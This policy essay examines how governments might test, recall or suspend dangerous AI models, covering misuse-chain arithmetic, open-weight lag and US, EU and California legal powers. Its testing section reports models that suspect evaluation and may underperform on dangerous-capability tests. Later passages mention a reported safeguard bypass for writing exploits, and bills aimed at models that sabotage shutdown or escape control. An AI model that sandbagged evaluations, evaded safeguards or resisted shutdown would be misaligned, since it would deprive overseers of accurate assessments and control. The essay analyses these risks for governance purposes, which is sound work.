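*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to approval by testing, which is that no theory comparable to those behind crash tests and drug trials explains how a large AI model will respond to a request it hasn't seen. Regulators can rely on a crash test because physics connects it to other crashes. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30. Regulators can similarly rely on drug trials because researchers know from biology which differences between patients matter.

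In one thought experiment, a regulator tests a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. By chance, every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does. The toy could pass by refusing only requests that contain that word, then explain how to build a bomb to a child who doesn't say "help". A larger test would remove this flaw, but nobody could be sure that no others remained.

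The argument is strong against any promise that a model is safe but much weaker against testing for danger, because a single demonstration can be enough to show that a model is dangerous. If a model breaks into a realistic network three times, a regulator doesn't need a theory of deep learning to conclude that it can break into such networks. So a regulator can have good grounds for refusing a release but never equally good grounds for approving one.

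Recent models may also behave differently if they detect signs of a test, whereas a patient's liver reacts to a drug the same way inside and outside a trial. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such suspicion than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic admits that this makes real behaviour harder to predict. For misuse, the main worry is that a model might do worse on a test of dangerous abilities than it would for an attacker.

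### A bottle, a service and a file

In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. The maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide. This was deliberate harm with a lawful product. The recall worked because shops could find the bottles and customers were eager to get rid of them, but someone who wants a dangerous AI model for an attack will try to keep it.

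| | What the maker can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Clear the shops within days and warn people who have it at home | Doses already taken |
| Hosted model | Change it or switch it off for everyone within minutes | Answers and software that users have saved; copies that thieves or imitators have made |
| Downloaded weights | Stop offering new downloads | Any existing copy, or anything made from it |

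A hosted model is therefore easier to withdraw than a drug, and two Anthropic models were suspended at very short notice in June 2026. Shutting out one dangerous user is harder. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts connected to a proposal to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park* quotes the company's report that the operator was back within days and later used subscriptions under new identities. Wain-Hobson, who has long campaigned against such research, sees no honest reason for the work. Anthropic says only that it blocked scientists whose work "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

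Rivals can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The new model would keep working even if the original were switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic both say people are attempting distillation without permission.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Containing a hosted model helps only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference, because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. Both figures measure general ability, so the delay for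 a specific danger, such as help with a virus, could be longer or shorter.

The difference between three and eight months matters to people who have to install patches. If an industry patches half of its remaining vulnerable systems every 180 days, about 71 per cent of the original number are still exposed after three months and 39 per cent after eight.

An open-weight developer can test a model before release as thoroughly as any other developer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes outside tests of the company's first open-weight model by the security firms Gray Swan and Irregular. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. A regulator should therefore test a version of an open-weight model without safeguards, after skilled people have tried to make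 it more dangerous. If that version passes, it matters much less that the model can't be recalled after release.

### What a recall could do

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is practical for hosted models, but an abrupt shutdown could hurt hospitals and security teams that depend on the service. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed in 2023 that developers prepare milder steps, such as limiting certain users or removing a single feature, and keep a full shutdown as the last resort.

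Something similar already happens for individual requests. When the classifiers in Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity question, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A regulator could require every large developer to keep an earlier version ready and to practise switching to it. The regulator could then recall one dangerous ability without interrupting people who use the model for other work.

"Recall" is a misleading word for downloaded weights. Authorities could order hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them. That would deter casual users, including many customers of undressing apps, but it wouldn't remove copies already on criminals' own computers. The hacking framework ARTEX apparently kept spreading after it was withdrawn.

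A better option is to delay publishing a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed. A developer could offer the model only through its own servers for six months, watch how people abuse it, and publish the weights if nothing alarming turned up. Researchers and small firms would have to wait, and some would use a rival's open model in the meantime. Patient attackers could also avoid misusing the model until the weights came out. Even so, the regulator would decide with six months of evidence from real users, which no test before release can supply.

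## At which step does a control prevent most harm?

Holding back a model's weights for six months delays attackers, but also delays everyone with a lawful use for them. Whether the delay is worth it depends partly on what other obstacles attackers face. If DNA suppliers would have turned most attackers away anyway, the delay adds little protection.

### What lawful users lose

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) sets out a way to weigh such drawbacks. It divides the route to harm into three stages, called the Misuse Chain: someone gains the capability, the misuse hurts people, and society responds. The paper generally favors intervening late, when people can see what the attacker has done. A restriction on capability comes earlier, so it also affects innocent users. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing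 his campaign in a funny hat.

They call this cost the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and calculate it by multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (harm of an average misuse ÷ benefit of an average use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on a misuse caught ÷ effect on a use caught)

The paper's text inverts the second ratio, but the formula makes sense as written here. If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

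Suppose one request in 100,000 is a misuse, and each misuse does 50,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The value ratio is then 0.5. Removing the ability from the model stops every misuse and every lawful use, so the targetedness ratio is 1. The product of the two ratios is 0.5, which is below 1, so the restriction isn't worth it. A filter that stops 90 per cent of misuses and 1 per cent of lawful requests has a targetedness ratio of 90, which gives a product of 45, so it is well worth having. If a misuse did ten million times as much harm as an ordinary request does good, the value ratio would be 100, and even removing the ability would be justified.

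Nobody can estimate the value ratio well for a rare catastrophe, so the formula is better for comparing two controls on the same ability, since the ratio is the same for both.

Anderljung and Hazell think the case for restricting a capability is strongest when later measures don't do enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be well targeted. Toxic chemicals meet the first two conditions. In 2021 two researchers changed a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 candidates on an old laptop. But the researchers had built the program from public software and data, so Anderljung and Hazell expect controls on chemical suppliers to matter even more than controls on such programs. Restrictions on phishing are hard to target because phishing looks so much like marketing, so they prefer controls that lawful users barely notice,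 such as making a model's output traceable, which helps people who intervene later.

### Living with models that already exist

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a capability has spread and looks for ways to reduce the damage. Anderljung also worked on this paper, which adds to the earlier one more than it disputes it. A society can make harmful use more difficult or risky (avoidance), keep it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). Against terrorists who hack power grids, these could be agreements to prosecute them across borders, AI tools that patch weaknesses, and drills for restarting the grid.

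Bernardi and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think restrictions on models will weaken as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, a total of 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

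The two papers classify controls on physical materials differently. Anderljung and Hazell treat the screening of DNA orders as a restriction on a capability, though not an AI one. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, it is a form of avoidance because it keeps a user from a resource that the attack requires. The second classification is more helpful here because cheaper training undermines controls on models but doesn't make physical materials easier to obtain. The argument that capability controls are doomed therefore doesn't extend to materials.

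### An invented year of attacks

All the numbers in this example are invented. They describe private individuals who want to cause a biological catastrophe.

| Step | Share who get through | People or attacks left each year |
|---|---|---|
| Want to attack | | 1,000 |
| Get useful help from AI | 50% | 500 |
| Obtain materials | 20% | 100 |
| Succeed in production | 5% | 5 |
| Attack | 50% | 2.5 |
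| Attack is not contained | 40% | 1.0 |

With no further controls, there is one catastrophe a year on average.

Suppose developers' safeguards halve the number of people who get useful help, but after four months someone publishes an equivalent open-weight model. (Estimates of the real lag run from three to eight months.) The rate halves for a third of the year and then returns to normal, so the year's average is ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 1.0, or about 0.83 of the normal rate. If suppliers instead halve the share of people who obtain materials for the whole year, the average is 0.5.

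The control on materials prevents more harm only because it lasts longer. Halving any one of the five percentages for a full year prevents half a catastrophe. The difference grows in the second year, when the suppliers prevent another half a catastrophe but the safeguards no longer prevent anything because the open-weight model is still available. Developers could do somewhat better by holding back each new generation of models, so that attackers always had to work with an older one.

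The step with the smallest percentage still deserves special attention, because its percentage can rise the most. AI help can reach at most twice as many people as in the example, but the success rate in production could rise twentyfold. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), a method for estimating how dangerous a model's instructions are, treats building a weapon as a critical bottleneck for private groups. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that biological design tools and laboratory automation are already weakening the physical barriers. If production succeeded 25 per cent of the time, the example would give five catastrophes a year, and halving access to materials would still leave 2.5.

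### When attackers switch

So far the example assumes that a person refused by one developer gets no help from anyone. But that person can try another company's model or download an older one, so a restriction removes only the advantage of the restricted model over the best substitute. Suppose the substitute gives a 4 per cent chance of success in production instead of 5. Halving access to the better model for a year then lowers the figure only from 1.0 to 0.9, and halving it for four months lowers the figure to 0.97. Drug users made a similar substitution when they moved from crush-resistant OxyContin to heroin.

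A restriction achieves most when one developer is far ahead or when all the leading developers apply it, because attackers can otherwise switch to another model. Lawful users can switch too, which reduces their loss, but many won't bother. A student may give up after a model refuses a question about viruses, while someone planning an attack has a strong reason to keep looking.

Buyers of materials also switch suppliers. If three in five rejected buyers find a supplier that doesn't check, the control on materials leaves 0.8 catastrophes a year instead of 0.5. If more than two in three do, it leaves more catastrophes than the four-month restriction would if nobody switched models. Even closing a route completely may achieve less than it seems to, because attackers may have another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives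 the standard formula for the chance that at least one of two independent routes works, P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). If each route works half the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and closing one route reduces that to 50 per cent.

### Who gets stopped

Multiplying the percentages is correct even if the steps affect each other, as long as each percentage is calculated only among people who passed all the earlier steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines its probabilities this way. But a control can change who reaches the later steps, which changes the later percentages.

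Suppose that of the 100 people who obtain materials, 90 are novices with a 1 per cent chance of success in production and ten are trained scientists with a 41 per cent chance. They still produce five successes. Now suppose suppliers turn away 50 novices but none of the scientists, who can pass a customer check. This halves the number of people who obtain materials, but 4.5 successes remain and the yearly figure is 0.9.

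How much the choice of step matters depends on who the attackers are. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological risk as a chain of steps and found that the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. In their model, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. If AI takes over some of the steps, stopping novices becomes more valuable. Montague (2023), replying to them, would put intelligence work first, because a programme capable of making a biological weapon leaves large traces. That should work better against a government or a well-funded sect than against a scientist working alone.

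Dependence between steps can also strengthen the case for restricting models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates, in what it acknowledges is a subjective judgement, that a single protein-design model could make four of the seven steps to a biological attack easier. If a tool doubled the chance of success at each of four steps, it would raise the overall chance sixteenfold, and keeping it from an attacker would prevent all four gains.

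### What four months could buy

Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that society has time to prepare. If health officials use the four months to halve the share of attacks that escape containment, from 40 to 20 per cent, the rate stays at 0.5 for the rest of the year. The year's total is then 0.5, the same as with the control on materials. The improvement would also carry over into later years.

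The restriction accounts for only part of this reduction, though. If officials had made the same improvement in the same four months with no restriction, the total would have been 0.67. The restriction itself still prevents only about 0.17 of a catastrophe, unless the defenders could not have done the work without early access to the model or without the warning.

Four months looks too short to prepare fully for a biological attack. Officials could buy protective equipment and train hospital staff in that time, but probably not develop and distribute a vaccine. Without a plan for using the time, a delay does little more than postpone attacks.

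### A cyberattack has no DNA supplier

In the invented example, the materials step stopped four out of five of the people who reached it. Hackers don't face that obstacle. They need a computer, a connection and a weakness in the target, and none of their suppliers is likely to notice anything odd. They can also repeat an attack easily, so halving the chance that each attempt works may only lead them to try twice as often. Because hackers face fewer obstacles, it matters more whether they can get a capable model and whether the target has patched its systems.

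If a software maker fixes a security hole during a four-month delay, customers who install the patch will already be protected against that hole when an open-weight equivalent of the restricted model appears. Defenders can also use the restricted model to find the hole, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos, so the delay is more useful than it would be in biology.

Restricting access also does more harm here, because it can hinder defenders, as it did at Hugging Face. Vetting customers should do less harm than refusing everyone, though a small hospital may struggle to get approved.

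Murray and colleagues estimated where AI helps hackers most, using nine models of cyberattacks that ranged from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect in one of the models, and the researchers used language models in place of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. By these estimates, AI increases the expected harm in seven of the nine models. Of the 14 types of step considered, AI was estimated to help most with getting into the network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. An operator can make all three harder with login checks, limits on what software may run, and separate backups.

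These estimates reflect AI as it was in October 2025, before Mythos. In the one case both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the language models did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, proposes using the estimates more modestly, to find the bottlenecks in each type of attack and direct defensive resources there.

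### What would change the ranking

For biological attacks by private individuals, controls on materials probably rank first for now. They stay useful longer than a lead in AI does, and *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls DNA synthesis "a key choke point" because it turns a digital design into something physical. They are also cheap for lawful users. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that screening software generally costs fairly little and that the larger expense is skilled staff to review doubtful orders. For cyberattacks, patching and isolating systems rank first, followed closely by early access for defenders.

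Both rankings could change.

| Step | Regimes that act there | What would raise its rank | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from AI | Premarket approval; customer checks like those in drug law; export controls on chips | A trial in which the newest models help novices far more than the best open-weight model does | Open-weight models that catch up within weeks |
| Materials | Precursor control; DNA screening; the Chemical Weapons Convention | Undercover orders that nearly every supplier refuses | Undercover buyers who quickly find a careless supplier |
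| Production | Oversight of dual-use research; arms-control inspections | Commercial automated laboratories that attackers have to use | Cheap equipment that lets novices succeed at home |
| Attack | Police and intelligence work; treaties between states | Plots that investigators regularly discover in time | Attackers who leave no trace beforehand |
| Containment, or patching and recovery | Public-health and critical-infrastructure governance | Exercises in which officials contain the damage within days | Harm that spreads before anyone notices |

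The ranking of controls on materials is the least certain. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening against lists of known dangers will increasingly miss agents designed with AI. If makers of screening software can't keep up, controlling access to the design tools will matter more.

Forecasts give some idea of how large such effects really are. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had made novices five times as likely to succeed in a new laboratory trial. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, whereas in the invented example a fivefold rise at one step would mean five times as many catastrophes. The forecasters presumably think that much of the danger lies elsewhere, and their forecasts also cover outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents.

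The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts about controls at two steps together. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if frontier models also had to stay closed and well guarded and DNA companies had to screen their orders and customers. The experts therefore expected the two measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but the joint figure doesn't show which would remove more. Asking them about each measure separately would be far cheaper than another laboratory trial.

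## Who may stop a release, and on what proof?

A control on AI models works only if somebody has the legal power to impose it. When the US government stopped two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had no law written for that purpose and used an export rule.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Fable 5 had safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers.

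On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, the kind of private order that had earlier restricted Nvidia's chips. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

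A second letter on 26 June let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained suspended, so Commerce evidently trusted the partners more than the safeguards. On 30 June it ended the controls on both models (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

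The government acted after an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to press reports that Mayer Brown cites. The method supposedly let the model find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also called the vulnerabilities minor and common to other models.

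Outsiders couldn't judge who was right, because by mid-June the government hadn't published the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security said Commerce should at least explain what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order came before the government could have started the voluntary testing that President Trump had announced ten days earlier. The order also raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, which the administration's allies denied. The suspicion may have been unfounded, but people are likely to suspect such motives when an order is secret and targets one company.

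### An export that never left the country

Mayer Brown reports that the letter cited two legal grounds. Commerce can impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Both were a stretch. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. A rule about Chinese and Russian spies is also an odd basis for denying access to ordinary users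 in countries such as Canada.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter cancelled, and the case was still pending when Commerce withdrew the controls. Such suits are hard to win because the export-control statute exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

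### The European Commission's power to recall

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models. It classes the most capable ones as having "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model doesn't need permission to release it, but must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the parameters from theft.

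The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. It can then ask the developer to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers normally get at least ten working days to comment before the Commission acts, though it can skip this step in an emergency. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

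Oddly, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to ask for measures that reduce a risk, but a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Judges would probably insist on good evidence for a withdrawal anyway, since EU law requires public measures to be proportionate.

Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so mass manipulation by a chatbot could qualify. The main American bills instead count deaths, injuries and property damage.

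A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their legal duties. Companies that sign it promise to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, to check each model against them before release and to send the Commission's AI Office a report. The company still decides whether its model passes. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. They have the same legal duties as everyone else but must find their own way to show that they comply.

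The Commission would have reasons to hesitate before ordering a withdrawal, its strongest power. Most leading models are American, so a withdrawal would cut European businesses off from tools their competitors still had, and the US government would probably treat it as a trade dispute.

### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

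1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decides in writing that there isn't time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. Commerce must show it the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The secretary has 30 days to decide.
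3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The secretary can't issue another on the same facts.
4. To continue the suspension, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime.

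A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The single-incident rule leaves out much misuse. If criminals used a model for 100,000 frauds of $50,000 each, the victims would lose $5 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the secretary couldn't use this power to protect Americans from lawful surveillance by federal agencies.

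The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which is broader than the usual meaning of "imminent". A risk can be present for years without an attack being close. Under a literal reading, any model that could plausibly help someone kill 50 people might qualify from the day it was finished. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, and much of the bill's effect depends on which reading courts adopt.

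The June case would raise another question under the bill, because Anthropic said other models had the same weakness. The bill excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a rival chatbot's answers wouldn't trigger that exclusion. But a separate clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that help from a rival's public chatbot is publicly available.

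The Commerce Department could raise the bill's computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the law would miss a growing number of dangerous models as training became more efficient. But an order suspending a model would also cover modified copies of it and new models trained largely on its answers. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them violate it, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the model's parameters.

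Violations carry financial penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations also carry up to ten years in prison. A developer that earned $100 million a day could afford the financial penalties, so the threat of prison would probably do more to make developers comply.

### A judge instead of a cabinet member

Anthropic offered Congress its own draft bill in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico and Reuters, describes a similar threshold: a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

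The Commerce Department couldn't suspend a model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so, and no other part of the government could suspend one. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to tell the department within 72 hours if an assessment found an imminent risk.

Anthropic has obvious reasons to like this idea. Commerce had shut off its best models for nearly three weeks without a hearing, and the Pentagon had excluded it from contracts. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike products that can be shut off overnight. But self-interest doesn't make the idea wrong. Judges already issue emergency orders within hours when lawyers show them good reason. They know less about AI than Commerce's testers, but they are much harder for a president to pressure.

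Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full powers "absent a strong federal law", so the override fits that position only if the draft counts as strong.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he proposed mandatory risk assessments before training, independent safety tests, and government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He said Anthropic already does much of this, so the rules might burden its competitors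 more.

### Other drafts in Congress

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between three senators: Majority Leader John Thune, fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. In mid-September the senators hadn't published a text or agreed on how strong the power to block releases should be. They disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests.

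Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down and would let the department order them to do so after an incident. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists the incidents, including sabotage of a shutdown command and "unintended conduct" that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Those thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the sponsors had rogue AI systems in mind. When a model does what a terrorist asks, it's doubtful that its conduct counts as unintended.

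Even the break-in at Hugging Face, which came days before the bill, might not have qualified under it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing, and the agents had been taking a test.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to drug approval. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring developers to take a test is weaker than requiring them to pass it, but they could not opt out of testing.

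### What states and the White House can compel

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, treats them as laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish its safety framework or report an incident, but it can't order the developer to hold back a model.

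California may soon go further and allow emergency orders that halt a model at once. Its government published recommendations for such orders on 16 November. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift it when the danger passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

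*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that California officials would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger itself. Companies would have to plan shutdowns with their cloud providers and let outsiders test the plans regularly. A model already running on someone else's servers would still be hard to switch off, according to the recommendations. They are not binding yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will work with the legislature to pass them.

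The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the three areas that Trahan's office lists. It would also stop states from requiring developers to get state approval before a release. An emergency halt isn't on the list, so California's plan might survive, although a developer would argue in court that federal law displaces it.

In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord can't compel them to keep these promises, though a company that broke them would suffer some embarrassment.

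| | Trigger | Who decides | Proof needed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter (US export law) | Threat to national security; risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department | None shown in public | Very limited court review |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk or breach of duties | European Commission | Withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate" | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court |
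| Senate draft | Model judged unsafe | Federal government | Unsettled | Federal court |
| Anthropic's October draft | Nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act, with fewer causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Enough to persuade the judge; exact standard not reported | Presumably a higher court |
| California's recommendations | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | State officials | Compelling evidence | State court, while the order stands |

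### How sure should officials be?

The FDA puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but under all of these powers a model goes on sale unless someone shows that it is dangerous. This rule suits tests that can prove danger but not safety. But if officials are slow, understaffed or afraid of a lawsuit, a dangerous model stays on sale.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much certainty it makes sense to demand before suspending a release. Suppose a suspension costs users and the developer $10 million a day and, if officials are right about the danger, prevents a $10 billion attack. A 45-day suspension costs $450 million, so on average it is worthwhile if the chance that officials are right is above 4.5 per cent. If repairing the flaw takes only seven days, the suspension costs $70 million and the chance need only be above 0.7 per cent.

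A court that required proof that a disaster was more likely than not would therefore allow many disasters worth preventing. But officials who acted whenever the odds reached 5 per cent would be wrong about 19 times in 20, and each mistake would cost an innocent developer a lot of business and hurt the hospitals and security teams that use the model to protect others. Officials should be able to stop a release briefly on weak evidence, but should need better evidence to extend the stop. The FRONTIER Act follows this principle, at least on paper. By contrast, the June letter set the same conditions on day 14 as on day 1, and Anthropic had no date by which it could expect them to end.

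Officials also need agreed ways of measuring danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one federal plan, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating cyber and biological abilities, and that the plan would have the government develop them later with the firms whose models it evaluates. The same problem would arise under the FRONTIER Act. The secretary must apply Commerce's published methods to a model before making a final finding, but only if Commerce has published any. A secretary who wanted more discretion could delay publishing them.

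### Speed, secrecy and the right to answer

Speed is the best argument for the June letter. If the report about Fable 5 had been right, every day of legal argument would have given attackers another day with the model. Officials also had a good reason for some secrecy, because publishing a method for getting round safeguards makes it available to everyone.

Neither reason justifies keeping the details from Anthropic, the only company that could repair the flaw. If Anthropic's account is accurate, officials told it to fix a problem without saying in writing exactly what the problem was. The hearing that the FRONTIER Act provides would therefore help with safety as well as fairness. It would also let the developer test a tip from another company, which might be a public service or an attempt to hurt a competitor.

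The bill gives developers limited protection in the first weeks, because courts can hear only constitutional claims until the secretary issues a final order. Under the bill, the June suspension could still have lasted all eighteen days without a judge looking at the evidence. The official who runs the hearing would work for the secretary who issued the order. Commerce wouldn't have to publish a provisional order, but it would have to send Congress a copy within three days and publish its reasons if it later withdrew the order.

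The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened in June. But officials could cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from Chinese spies, and the developer would then have to persuade a court that the real reason was an imminent catastrophic risk.

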